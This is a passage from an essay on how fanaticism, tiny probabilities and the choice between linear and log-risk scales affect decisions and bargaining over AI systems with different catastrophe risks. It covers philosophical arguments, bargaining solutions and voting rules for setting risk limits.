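*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines separate versions of fanaticism for good and bad outcomes. Positive fanaticism is the view that for any finite good and any probability above zero, some finite good is so great that having that probability of getting it is better than having the first good for certain. Negative fanaticism, the version relevant to safety, is the view that for any finite loss and any probability above zero, some finite loss is so great that suffering the first loss for certain is better than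 facing that probability of the second.

In ordinary cases, this kind of sacrifice is caution. Russell describes Kayla, who skips her mother's birthday party because her cough might be COVID and her grandfather will be there. She has very probably disappointed her mother for nothing, but few people would call her unreasonable. A fanatic extends the same reasoning to any odds, even one in 10¹⁰⁰, if the possible loss is bad enough.

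### Fixed stakes and unlimited stakes

If L is fixed, a linear scale does not lead to fanaticism, because a small enough r always becomes negligible.

The trouble starts if possible catastrophes can have ever larger stakes. Giving up a quarter of the benefit to remove a risk r is worthwhile whenever the stake L exceeds 0.25/r, so at r = 10⁻³⁰, L has to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁹. Someone who counts the 10⁵² future people in Bentham's Bulldog's example can easily reach this. If she thinks the system's full benefit is worth a billion lives, her stake in avoiding extinction is about 10⁴³. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that for anyone who maximises expected value, being fanatical (they say "reckless") is equivalent to placing no limit on how good or bad outcomes can be.

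### The price of a nine

The log-risk scale has a different fault, which appears even when the stakes are fixed. Suppose a stakeholder values each nine equally and is indifferent between B and C. She would then trade 0.25 of the benefit for three nines, or a twelfth for each nine, so she would give up the whole benefit to reduce a risk from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻²⁴. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, that reduction prevents 0.008 expected deaths. Someone with a linear scale who is also indifferent between B and C would give up a quarter of a millionth of the benefit for the same reduction.

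The severity of the catastrophe makes no difference to her. She would give up just as much if it killed one person, although she would then be preventing only a trillionth of a death in expectation. She could try to account for severity by using the logarithm of the expected loss, which is log L minus the number of nines. But log L is the same for every system, so it cancels when she compares them. Or she could give up less for each nine when the catastrophe is milder. If she gave up a tenth as much per nine, she would still give up the whole benefit, but for 120 nines instead of twelve.

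A fanatic, in the philosophers' sense, thinks that a bad enough outcome outweighs any sacrifice, even if its probability stays fixed at a tiny value. The stakeholder who counts nines keeps giving up benefit to make the same catastrophe less likely, however small its probability already is. She isn't a fanatic as long as every option carries some risk (an option with zero risk would have infinite value for her). If moving from B to C meant giving up 0.3 of the benefit instead of 0.25, she would refuse even if the catastrophe were a trillion times worse, whereas a fanatic would agree once it was bad enough.

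Neither attitude has a level below which probabilities stop mattering, so both can lead someone to give up something valuable for a change in probability that almost certainly makes no difference and that nobody can verify. They need different remedies, though, because a limit on nines, such as the one that comes from allowing for flawed safety arguments, does not address unlimited stakes.

### The devil's offers

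Fanaticism follows from premises that most people accept, even though it sounds like a view nobody would choose. In Beckstead and Thomas's main example, you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Then he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems well worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and you die that night.

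The argument has two premises. First, a large enough increase in a payoff can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. Second, betterness is *transitive*, so if each ticket is better than the one before, the last is better than the first. Together they imply fanaticism, so anyone who wants to avoid it has to reject at least one of them. Beckstead and Thomas call rejecting the first premise being "timid".

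The same reasoning works for losses. Start with the certain loss of a quarter of the benefit. At each step, make the loss ten times greater and its probability 0.1% lower, which seems to make things worse. After about 20,700 steps, the probability is one in a billion. A one-in-a-billion chance of some enormous loss is therefore worse than losing a quarter of the benefit for certain. (The loss in this argument is absurdly large. On a linear scale, a stake of 250 million would be enough.)

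Most opponents reject the first premise. A commenter on the forum post *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* objects that a version of it assumes more than it seems to, because the same small reduction in probability has to be acceptable at every stage. But Beckstead and Thomas derive a case of the premise from even milder steps. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on, and saves 1,000 people if it is. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000, but it would then fail 1% of the time and save only 999. This is clearly an improvement. The next version has the same failure rate and saves 100,000 people, or 998 when it fails. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people when it works and nobody when it fails. The chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%, and a timid person may have to say that the original machine was at least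 as good.

### Wilkinson's arguments

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. His first argument resembles the devil's offers. His second is that opponents must accept one of two awkward positions. They can rank gambles differently when all the payoffs are multiplied by the same number, so that they accept a long shot when thousands of lives are at stake but refuse it, at the same odds, when every payoff is a trillion times larger. Or they can set a sharp probability cut-off. Below it, no payoff is good enough to beat a modest certain good, but at any probability above it, however slightly, some payoff is.

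His other two arguments concern events that nobody can affect. The guest essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains this kind of argument using a planet 500 light-years away. Here is a small version of it, in which the numbers are happy lives:

| | 40% chance | 20% chance | 20% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
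| Safe option plus planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risky option plus planet | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the totals in the last two rows, the risky option gives a higher chance of at least two lives (80% against 60%), at least three (60% against 40%) and at least four (40% against 20%). Both options guarantee at least one. The risky option therefore *stochastically dominates* the safe one, meaning it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Almost everybody agrees that a dominant option is better.

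The second premise is *separability*, the principle that what happens on a planet we cannot affect should not change how we rank our options. If the risky option is better with the planet included, it must also be better without it. The same construction works for a one-in-a-billion chance of about two billion lives, if the planet is equally likely to contain any number of lives up to nearly two billion. It also works for any smaller probability, so the two premises imply fanaticism.

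In his last argument, which he calls the Indology Objection, Wilkinson replaces separability with two weaker-looking principles. The first is that if nothing you could learn would make one option better than another, it isn't better now. Since the risky option is better while you are unsure about the planet, it must still be better after you learn some possible fact about the planet. The second principle is that a *known* fact about a distant place should not affect how you rank your options. So the risky option is better on its own. Someone who rejects this conclusion but prefers the risky option while unsure about the planet might have to admit that she would change her mind as soon as she learned about it, whatever she learned.

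### The case against fanaticism

Russell objects that separability and stochastic dominance contradict each other. Flip a dime until it lands heads. The better lottery produces 2, 4 or 8 lives if this takes one, two or three flips, and so on without end. The worse lottery has the same probabilities but always produces one life fewer. By dominance, the better lottery is preferable. By separability, two copies of it, one here and one on the distant planet, are preferable to two copies of the worse one. But a penny can link the two copies of the worse lottery like this:

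| | Penny heads: 1, 2 or 3 dime flips | Penny tails: 1, 2 or 3 dime flips |
|---|---|---|
| Better lottery, each copy | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4, 8 |
| Worse lottery here | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 7, 15 |
| Worse lottery on the planet | 3, 7, 15 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Total from two worse lotteries | 4, 8, 16 | 4, 8, 16 |

Each copy of the worse lottery still has the right probabilities, producing one life half the time, three lives a quarter of the time and seven an eighth of the time. But two copies of the worse lottery produce the same number of lives as two copies of the better one however the coins land, so the two worse copies together can't be less good.

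Defenders of fanaticism can restrict separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes, since their argument requires only this restricted version. Russell thinks this leaves the debate unstable, because the general principles count against fanaticism while restricted versions support it. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. The restriction seems hard to justify. If distant lives are irrelevant because we can't affect them, it shouldn't matter how many outcomes our gambles have.

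Endless lotteries also cause problems for fanatics directly. *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) describes a lottery whose prizes grow so fast that a fanatic prefers a ticket to any prize it could win. Whatever she wins, she would trade it for a ticket in a new lottery, even one with slightly smaller prizes, so she can predict that she will give up her winnings for a worse ticket than her first. A fanatic can reply that nobody will ever run such a lottery, but that doesn't make the preference more sensible.

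The most common objection is that fanaticism is absurd. Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. For instance, jurors are as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as with a one-in-a-million chance. As we saw with insurance and chemical plants, people often fail to distinguish risks that differ by several nines. This weakens the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, but it also gives us reason to doubt the feeling that each of the devil's offers is a good one.

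### Pascal's mugging

Fanatics also seem easy to swindle. In a thought experiment known as *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger demands your money and promises something wonderful in return. If you don't believe him, he promises something even better. If you are a fanatic, you will eventually have to pay unless your confidence in him falls at least as fast as his promises grow.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two long shots. In the first, a man offers to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension in exchange for your pocket change. In the second, a warlord will release medicine for millions of children if you pay her and it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Many people would refuse the man and pay the warlord, even if the two offers have the same expected value. Kaczmarek suggests that people may ignore an *outlandish* outcome, one that could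 happen only if the world worked in a way they hardly believe possible. Snow in Los Angeles is not outlandish in this sense, although it is unlikely.

This is a sensible way to deal with magicians, but it helps little with B and C. If their catastrophe probabilities come from a world model that the parties accept, neither catastrophe is outlandish, and people still have to weigh them. The principle could even be dangerous for safety work, because people who ignore whatever their best models exclude could overlook mistakes in those models, like the one about lithium-7 in the Castle Bravo test.

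Someone who counts nines isn't swayed when the mugger promises more, because the size of the outcome doesn't affect her decision. But she would give up the whole benefit to a salesman who offered to reduce her risk from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻²⁴.

### Limiting utility

The standard way to avoid fanaticism is to limit utility. One can hold that there is a limit to how bad outcomes can be, or that outcomes can be arbitrarily bad but a rational person's utilities for gambles still have a limit.

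If the limit corresponds to a stake of 100,000, the stakeholder prefers B to C however bad the catastrophe is. If it corresponds to a stake of a million, she chooses C when the catastrophe is bad enough, but she would never give up a quarter of the benefit to remove a risk below one in four million.

A limit on how bad things can be is hard to defend. Beckstead and Thomas point out that further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. Limiting only utility, and not badness, leads to strange gambles. Suppose the death of eight billion people takes a stakeholder 99% of the way to her lower limit on utility. Rather than accept those deaths for certain, she should take a gamble with a 98% chance of a catastrophe a trillion times worse and a 2% chance that nothing bad happens.

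A limit on utility does not automatically limit L, because L is the loss from the catastrophe divided by the benefit, and the benefit can shrink. Suppose utility runs from 0 for extinction up to a limit of 1. If the world is at 0.9 and a system would add 0.01, L is about 90 and the stakeholder chooses B over C. If the world is at 0.999999, the same system might add only a ten-millionth, because so little room remains below the limit. L is then about ten million, and she chooses C.

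This example illustrates two objections. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that limited utility rules out fanaticism only when people choose between a certainty and a long shot. It may not restrain them at all when they choose between small changes to an already uncertain future, as they usually do in practice. Beckstead and Thomas object that how close the world is to the limit can depend on what happened in remote galaxies long ago. A discovery about extinct aliens could then change the choice between B and C, which would be odd.

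### Ignoring small probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of this *small-probability discounting*. Wilkinson notes that Smith's proposal has two readings and that only one excludes fanaticism. On the reading Smith prefers, the threshold below which probabilities count as zero is always lower than the probability of a gamble's least likely outcome, if the gamble has finitely many outcomes. Discounting would then not affect B or C, which have only two outcomes each.

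A fixed threshold does affect the choice. A stakeholder who ignores any probability below one in ten million treats C as risk-free but counts B's risk in full, so she chooses C if her stake is above 250,000. With a threshold of one in 100,000, she ignores both risks and chooses B, whatever her stake.

Suppose that B's one-in-a-million risk consists of a thousand separate hazards, each with a probability of one in a billion. The total risk is the same, but with a threshold of one in ten million she ignores every hazard and treats B as perfectly safe. A developer could make a system look harmless just by listing its hazards in more detail.

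The obvious reply is to add up every route to the same catastrophe before applying the threshold. This requires us to decide which catastrophes count as the same, since no two are exactly alike. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a 50% chance of ten more happy years. Those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any reasonable threshold. If we treat each way as a separate outcome, we ignore the whole offer.

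Beckstead and Thomas therefore suggest a better version, *tail discounting*, though they don't endorse it. It sets aside the very best and very worst outcomes of each option, up to a fixed total probability, and uses them only to break ties. Splitting a hazard into smaller ones doesn't change the total, so a thousand one-in-a-billion risks count the same as a single one-in-a-million risk. The verdict on B and C depends on how much of the tail a person sets aside.

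| Probability of worst outcomes set aside | Stake above which C beats B |
|---|---|
| None | about 250,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 278,000 |
| 1 in 2 million | about 500,000 |
| 1 in a million or more | B wins at any stake |

Tail discounting still has a problem with separate decisions. Suppose a regulator ignores the worst outcomes, up to a total probability of one in ten million, and approves a thousand systems like C, one at a time. She ignores the risk each time, yet together the systems are about as dangerous as B. She could assess all thousand approvals as a single policy, but then she has to decide how many decisions to group together, and the more she groups, the less she can ignore. On a linear scale the grouping hardly matters, because small risks add up to the same total however they are grouped.

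Kaczmarek mentions the further objection that people who ignore small probabilities will accept terrible risks for trivial rewards. If a stakeholder ignores C's risk, she should accept a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction for a cent. A tie-breaking rule doesn't help, since the extra cent means there is no tie.

Discounting also doesn't prevent fanaticism about small changes to large risks. Under tail discounting, lowering a 10% risk by a billionth still counts in full. To avoid fanaticism here too, people would have to ignore small differences in probability, and Tarsney shows that this gives them cyclic preferences. Suppose one of a million white tickets will be drawn at random, and drawing a red ticket would mean catastrophe. You would never give up a quarter of the benefit to remove a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, however bad it is, so you accept that much benefit in exchange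 for turning one ticket red, and you do the same for every other ticket. After a million trades, the catastrophe is certain and you have gained 250,000 times the full benefit. If your stake is above 250,000, you would rather be back where you started. To avoid the cycle, you have to refuse one of the trades.

### Uncertainty about everything else

The argument for fanaticism needed separability to extend its conclusion from people who are unsure about the distant planet to people who have no such uncertainty. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* rejects fanaticism and argues that we are in the same position as the people who are unsure about the planet. If we care about the total value of the world, we have to count the welfare of past people and animals and any life elsewhere, and we are uncertain about all of these. Earth's past alone makes the total uncertain by the equivalent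 of billions of human lives.

With enough of this *background uncertainty*, the option with the higher expected value often stochastically dominates the alternative, just as the risky option did in the table. Consider a choice between saving x lives for certain and gaining a probability p of preventing a catastrophe that would destroy an astronomically valuable future. On Tarsney's assumptions, preventing the catastrophe is the dominant option if p is greater than roughly

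x / S

where S is the spread of the background uncertainty, measured between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

Suppose S is ten billion lives and our systems risk human extinction. Choosing C over B removes a chance p of catastrophe, about one in a million, and gives up x, a quarter of the benefit. If the full benefit is worth 1,000 lives, x is 250 and x/S is one in 40 million, so C dominates. Even someone whose utility is bounded should then choose C, as long as her utility always rises with value. If the full benefit is worth a million lives, x/S is one in 40,000, far above p, and dominance doesn't determine which to choose. C dominates only when the full benefit is below about 40,000 lives.

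When neither option dominates, Tarsney thinks rational people may either follow expected value or prefer the safer gain. He uses this freedom to resist the most extreme demands. For example, you could conceivably be an asymptomatic carrier of a new disease that will wipe out humanity if you pass it on. If the future is valuable enough, maximising expected value might require you to avoid restaurants and wear protective equipment to work every day, but dominance probably doesn't require this.

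The approach has limits as a guide to bargaining. It assumes that value adds up across everyone who ever lives and that extreme values are not too improbable under the background uncertainty. A developer who cares mainly about her own profits has no such uncertainty about her total, so the argument gives her no reason to choose C.

It does separate C from the sacrifice that someone who counts nines would make. Reducing a risk from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻²⁴ lowers the probability by 10⁻¹². With the same spread of ten billion lives, dominance would require giving up the whole benefit only if it were worth less than a hundredth of a life.

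## What the choice of scale does to a bargain

A developer and a safety advocate have to agree on one of our three systems. The developer values only the benefit, and the advocate values only a low catastrophe probability. If they can't agree, they keep an existing system that delivers no benefit and has a catastrophe probability of one in 100.

The Nash solution is the system with the largest product of the two parties' gains over the outcome without a deal. The developer's gain is the system's share of the benefit. On a linear scale, the advocate's gain is the risk removed, 0.01 − r. On the log-risk scale, it is the number of nines beyond the existing system's two.

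| System | Developer's gain | Advocate's gain (linear) | Product | Advocate's gain (nines) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.009 | 0.0090 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.009999 | **0.0095** | 4 | 3.8 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.009999999 | 0.0070 | 7 | **4.9** |

B wins on the linear scale and C on the log-risk scale. B already removes 99.99% of the existing risk, so on the linear scale C can add almost nothing to the advocate's gain, while the developer loses about a quarter of his. Measured in nines, the advocate's gain is 75% larger under C than under B, which outweighs the developer's loss.

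The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, another well-known formula, gives the same two winners. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs 2008) describes it alongside Nash's. The rule measures each party's gain as a percentage of the most that party could get from any acceptable agreement. If the parties must pick a single system, it selects the one whose lower percentage is highest. On the linear scale that is B, which gives the developer 95% of his maximum and the advocate 99.99% of hers. In nines, B gives the advocate only 57% of her maximum, and C wins with 70% for the developer and 100% for the advocate.

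### Why a larger stake doesn't help

The Nash solution does not depend on the unit of each party's utility, so B still wins if the advocate multiplies her linear gains by a million. She therefore cannot change the outcome by arguing that a catastrophe would be far worse for her than losing the benefit would be for the developer.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, uses the freedom to choose units in his argument for maximizing the product of the gains. If we choose units in which B gives each party a gain of 1, then A gives the developer 1.05 and the advocate 0.90, and C gives them 0.74 and 1.0001. Both totals are below 2, so no random mixture of the systems can total more than 2. If the parties could divide a total gain of 2 in any way they liked, their positions would be identical, and a fair solution would give each party 1. Removing options they did not choose should not change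 their choice, so they should pick B. When gains are measured in nines, the same argument leads to C.

Suppose the advocate also values the benefit, and has a linear scale and a stake of a million. Her utility for the existing system is −10,000, and she gains 9,001 from A, 9,999.95 from B and 10,000.70 from C. The products of her gains and the developer's are about 9,001, 9,500 and 7,000. The bargain therefore selects B, which has the largest product, although she would choose C if the decision were hers alone.

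No stake is large enough to change this, because her gain from C is never more than about 1.0001 times her gain from B, and it would have to be 1.36 times as large to make up for the developer's loss. But if her stake is below about 195, the solution is A.

More bargaining power would help her in principle. Kıbrıs describes a weighted version of the Nash solution that uses each party's bargaining power as the exponent on its gain. For C to win, an advocate who values only safety would need about 3,000 times the developer's bargaining power.

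Rules that compare gains between people do respond to stakes, though not always in the way a safety advocate would like. Suppose she values only safety, and we measure her gains in units of the developer's full benefit. The utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of the gains, chooses C once her stake passes about 250,000. The egalitarian rule maximises the smaller of the two gains. With a stake of a million, the developer's gain is the smaller one whichever system they choose, so this rule picks A. Both rules need a common unit for the two parties, and under the utilitarian rule the advocate could get her way by claiming a larger stake. The Nash solution doesn't depend on the size of her stake, whether real or exaggerated.

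### What happens if talks fail

Now suppose the existing system is much safer, with a catastrophe probability of two in a million. The advocate would rather keep the existing system than accept A, which rules A out. On the linear scale, B reduces the probability by 1 millionth and C reduces it by 1.999 millionths. The products are 0.95 millionths for B and 1.40 millionths for C, so C wins.

The difference in risk between B and C is the same as before, but B now removes only half of the existing risk, and C removes nearly all of it. For an advocate who values only safety, the winner depends on the disagreement point as follows:

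| Catastrophe probability if talks fail | Winner on the linear scale | Winner on the log-risk scale |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 1 in 50 | A | C |
| Between about 3.8 in a million and 1 in 50 | B | C |
| Between 1 in a billion and about 3.8 in a million | C | C |

On the linear scale, the disagreement point determines whether the tiny difference between B and C affects the outcome, but C wins in every row on the log-risk scale.

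When an advocate also values the benefit, a high stake can make C win only if the existing risk at the disagreement point is low enough. With an existing risk of two in a million and a stake of a million, her products are 1.85 for B and 1.89 for C, so C wins narrowly. If her stake were below about 918,000, B would win. With an existing risk above 3.8 in a million, C cannot win at any stake.

If failed talks leave everyone with no system, the risk is already zero, so an advocate who values only safety has nothing to gain from a deal. An advocate who also values the benefit can still make a deal, and the solution depends on her stake. It is A for a stake below about 98, B up to about 435,000, and C above that.

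The parties therefore have reason to argue about what would happen without an agreement. A dangerous fallback helps the developer, who gets A if the existing risk is one in 20. A regulator could help the advocate by requiring that the existing system be made safer before talks begin. But if the developer can release A when talks fail, he loses by accepting either B or C, so no formula that leaves him at least as well off as he would be without a deal will select either one.

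### Claiming to think in nines

With an existing risk of one in 100, an advocate with a linear scale gets B if she reports her utility honestly and C if she claims to value each nine equally. If she has a stake of a million and also values the benefit, making the false claim gains her the equivalent of about three-quarters of the full benefit. The developer loses a quarter of the full benefit.

Economists have studied this kind of misreporting for decades. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, the European Union bargains with a candidate country over a tariff, which the country wants high and the EU wants low. If both report utilities that are linear in the tariff, the Nash solution is a tariff of 50%. If the country instead reports the square root of its utility, as though it were more averse to risk, the tariff falls to 33%.

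A party that seems afraid of risk also seems afraid that the talks will fail, so the formula gives it less. Kıbrıs credits Crawford and Varian (1979, *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*), among others, with showing that each party's best strategy is to report the least risk-averse utility it can. This holds when everyone knows how the parties rank the outcomes and the parties can lie only about their attitudes to risk.

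Measuring safety in nines goes further in this direction than a linear scale does. The advocate values the final billionths of probability far more than the same amount earlier on, so she seems willing to risk failure for a little more safety. Whatever the disagreement point, switching from linear gains to nines raises the product for the safer of two systems relative to the other.

Her claim can also backfire if the parties treat nines as a utility and average them. System D's risk is one in a billion or two in a thousand, depending on a coin toss. If D delivers the full benefit and C is not available, D's average of 5.85 nines gives a product of 3.85, which is higher than B's 3.8. The advocate then ends up with an overall risk of one in 1,000 instead of B's one in a million.

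The developer can exaggerate too. If he claims that his utility is the square of the share of the benefit, the products in nines become 1.0 for A, 3.61 for B and 3.43 for C, and B wins again.

A mediator can rule out much of this by restricting which utilities the parties may report. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) allows only utilities that are straight lines or that flatten out as a party gets more of a good, because it assumes everyone knows the parties aren't risk lovers. A similar restriction on safety would exclude nines. The mediator can also justify the restriction without questioning anyone's honesty, because a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility has to be linear in r. If the advocate insists that nines are her true utility, the mediator can ask whether she would accept D in place of a system with a known risk of 1.4 in a million.

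Requiring a linear scale doesn't stop the advocate from exaggerating her stake relative to the benefit. If the existing risk is two in a million and her true stake is 300,000, she prefers C but gets B if she reports that stake. She gets C if she claims a stake of a million.

Misreporting doesn't always lead to bad outcomes. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, shows that two people dividing several goods can both lie about their utilities and still arrive at a division that trading from equal incomes could have produced. Kıbrıs's 2002 paper finds similar results for public goods, whose cost people share. But these results concern goods that people can divide or pay for in varying amounts, whereas our two parties have only three systems to choose from.

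A bargaining rule that gave the same answer on every scale would remove the incentive to misreport the scale. But Kıbrıs's survey cites a 1969 result by the economist Lloyd Shapley showing that, when two parties have a continuous range of options, the only rules unaffected by all order-preserving changes of scale are those that give one party everything or always choose disagreement. With a short list of options, other rules are possible. The developer ranks the systems A, B, C and the advocate ranks them C, B, A, so the parties could pick the middle one, B. But if someone adds two slightly worse versions of C, the middle option becomes one of those versions.

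### Averaging limits on risk

The parties could each name the highest catastrophe probability they would accept and combine those limits, instead of bargaining over systems. For example, three parties might name 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹.

| Method | Collective limit | Systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | B and C |
| Geometric mean | 4.6 × 10⁻⁷ | C |
| Median | 10⁻⁶ | B and C |

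The arithmetic mean averages the limits on the linear scale, and the geometric mean averages their nines. The arithmetic mean is about 70 times as high. Only the median is the same on both scales, because taking logarithms does not change which limit is in the middle.

The median is also less sensitive to exaggeration. If the strictest party changes its limit from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³⁰, the geometric mean falls to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ and even C fails. If the most lenient party changes its limit from 10⁻⁴ to one in ten, the arithmetic mean rises to about one in 30 and even A passes. The median stays at one in a million in both cases. A party can move the median only by stating a limit on the other side of it, which moves the collective limit further from what that party wants.

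Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, recommend median-based procedures for this reason. They propose that everyone an AI system affects should help set requirements before its development begins, such as a maximum level of bias for software that filters job applications. The developer could deploy the finished system only if it met the agreed thresholds. They write that medians can limit the influence of outliers and strategic voting on those thresholds.

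There appears to be no established method for jointly choosing the thresholds and the quantities to measure. This is a serious gap for catastrophe probabilities, because the median is meaningless unless all the limits cover the same exposure.

With an even number of parties, the median can still depend on the choice of scale, because it is usually defined as the midpoint between the two middle limits. If those limits are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, the midpoint is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ on the linear scale and 3 × 10⁻⁸ on the log-risk scale. The parties can avoid this by agreeing in advance to use the stricter of the two middle limits.

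ARIA asked researchers for ways to find out which *societal risk curves*, a form of F-N curve, people would accept for AI. A median could work here too. Each stakeholder would draw a limit line, and the collective curve would follow the median limit at each number of deaths. Choosing linear or logarithmic axes would not change those median limits.

The median's weakness is that it doesn't reflect how much people have at stake. If our three parties have linear scales, their limits for a system with the full benefit imply stakes of 10,000, a million and a billion times that benefit. Adding up their utilities, with the benefit counted as one unit for each party, would give a collective limit of about three in a billion. The median limit is more than 300 times as high. It would stay the same if the strictest party's stake were a trillion, and two parties with little to lose could outvote one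 that faces ruin.

Like any threshold, the median limit also does not account for the downsides of caution or settle the choice between B and C. Bachmann and colleagues want a separate authorisation for each use of a system, which would at least let people set looser limits where the benefits are larger.

### Vetoes for minorities

Taking the median amounts to approving a system if a majority can accept its risk. Dong and colleagues treat majority approval as one way to ensure an option has enough support, and combine it with protection for minorities. As in the simpler veto rule described earlier, only people's rankings and acceptance thresholds count.

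In their *approval-weighted veto core*, a group's power to block an option depends on how many people accept that option. The group's members must all find the option unacceptable. They can block it if

(size of the group) / (number who accept the option) > 1 − (share of options that the whole group ranks higher)

Suppose 70 of 100 people rank the systems A, B, C and accept all three. The other 30 rank them C, B, A and accept only C. For A, the left side is 30/70, or 0.43. The minority prefers both other systems to A, so the right side is one-third, and the minority can block A. The minority prefers only C to B, so for B the right side is two-thirds, and the minority cannot block it. B and C therefore remain. Under the simpler veto rule, A would also have remained, because blocking it takes more than a third of all voters.

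The researchers compared several rules on data from elections, kidney allocation and other moral decisions. In all nine election surveys, the simpler veto rule let through options that fewer than half the voters accepted. In 37 of 60 kidney-allocation cases, majority approval alone let through options that a united minority could have blocked under the simpler veto rule. The approval-weighted version avoided both problems, as it is mathematically guaranteed to do. None of the data concerned tiny probabilities of catastrophe.

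Dong and colleagues also consider a further step that excludes any option somebody rejects if there is another that everyone accepts. In our example, this leaves only C, so the minority gets its favourite. The step also gives people a strong reason to misstate their thresholds, because even one person could eliminate B by calling it unacceptable, as long as everyone accepted C. The majority could respond by calling C unacceptable, which would leave only B. Dong and colleagues assume that people vote truthfully and leave such strategies for later work.

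Under these rules, nobody gains by claiming to think in nines if the claim leaves her ranking and threshold unchanged. The drawback is that the rules ignore how strongly people feel. If everyone else accepts A, a group of 24 people in 100 cannot block it under the approval-weighted rule, even if a catastrophe would kill them all and only inconvenience the rest.

The share of voters needed to block A also depends on the list of options. With three systems, a group needs just over 25% of the voters to block A if everyone else accepts it. If the developer lists ten nearly identical versions of A alongside B and C, the group needs more than 45% to block all ten.

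When the options form a continuous range, Dong and colleagues measure a group's veto by the share of the range it covers, so the choice between linear and logarithmic scales matters again. Suppose people can choose any catastrophe probability from one in 100 to one in a billion, and a third of them reject every risk above one in a billion and always prefer less risk. Under the simpler veto rule, they can block everything above about one in 150 if the range is measured linearly in r, or everything above about one in 22,000 if it is measured in nines.
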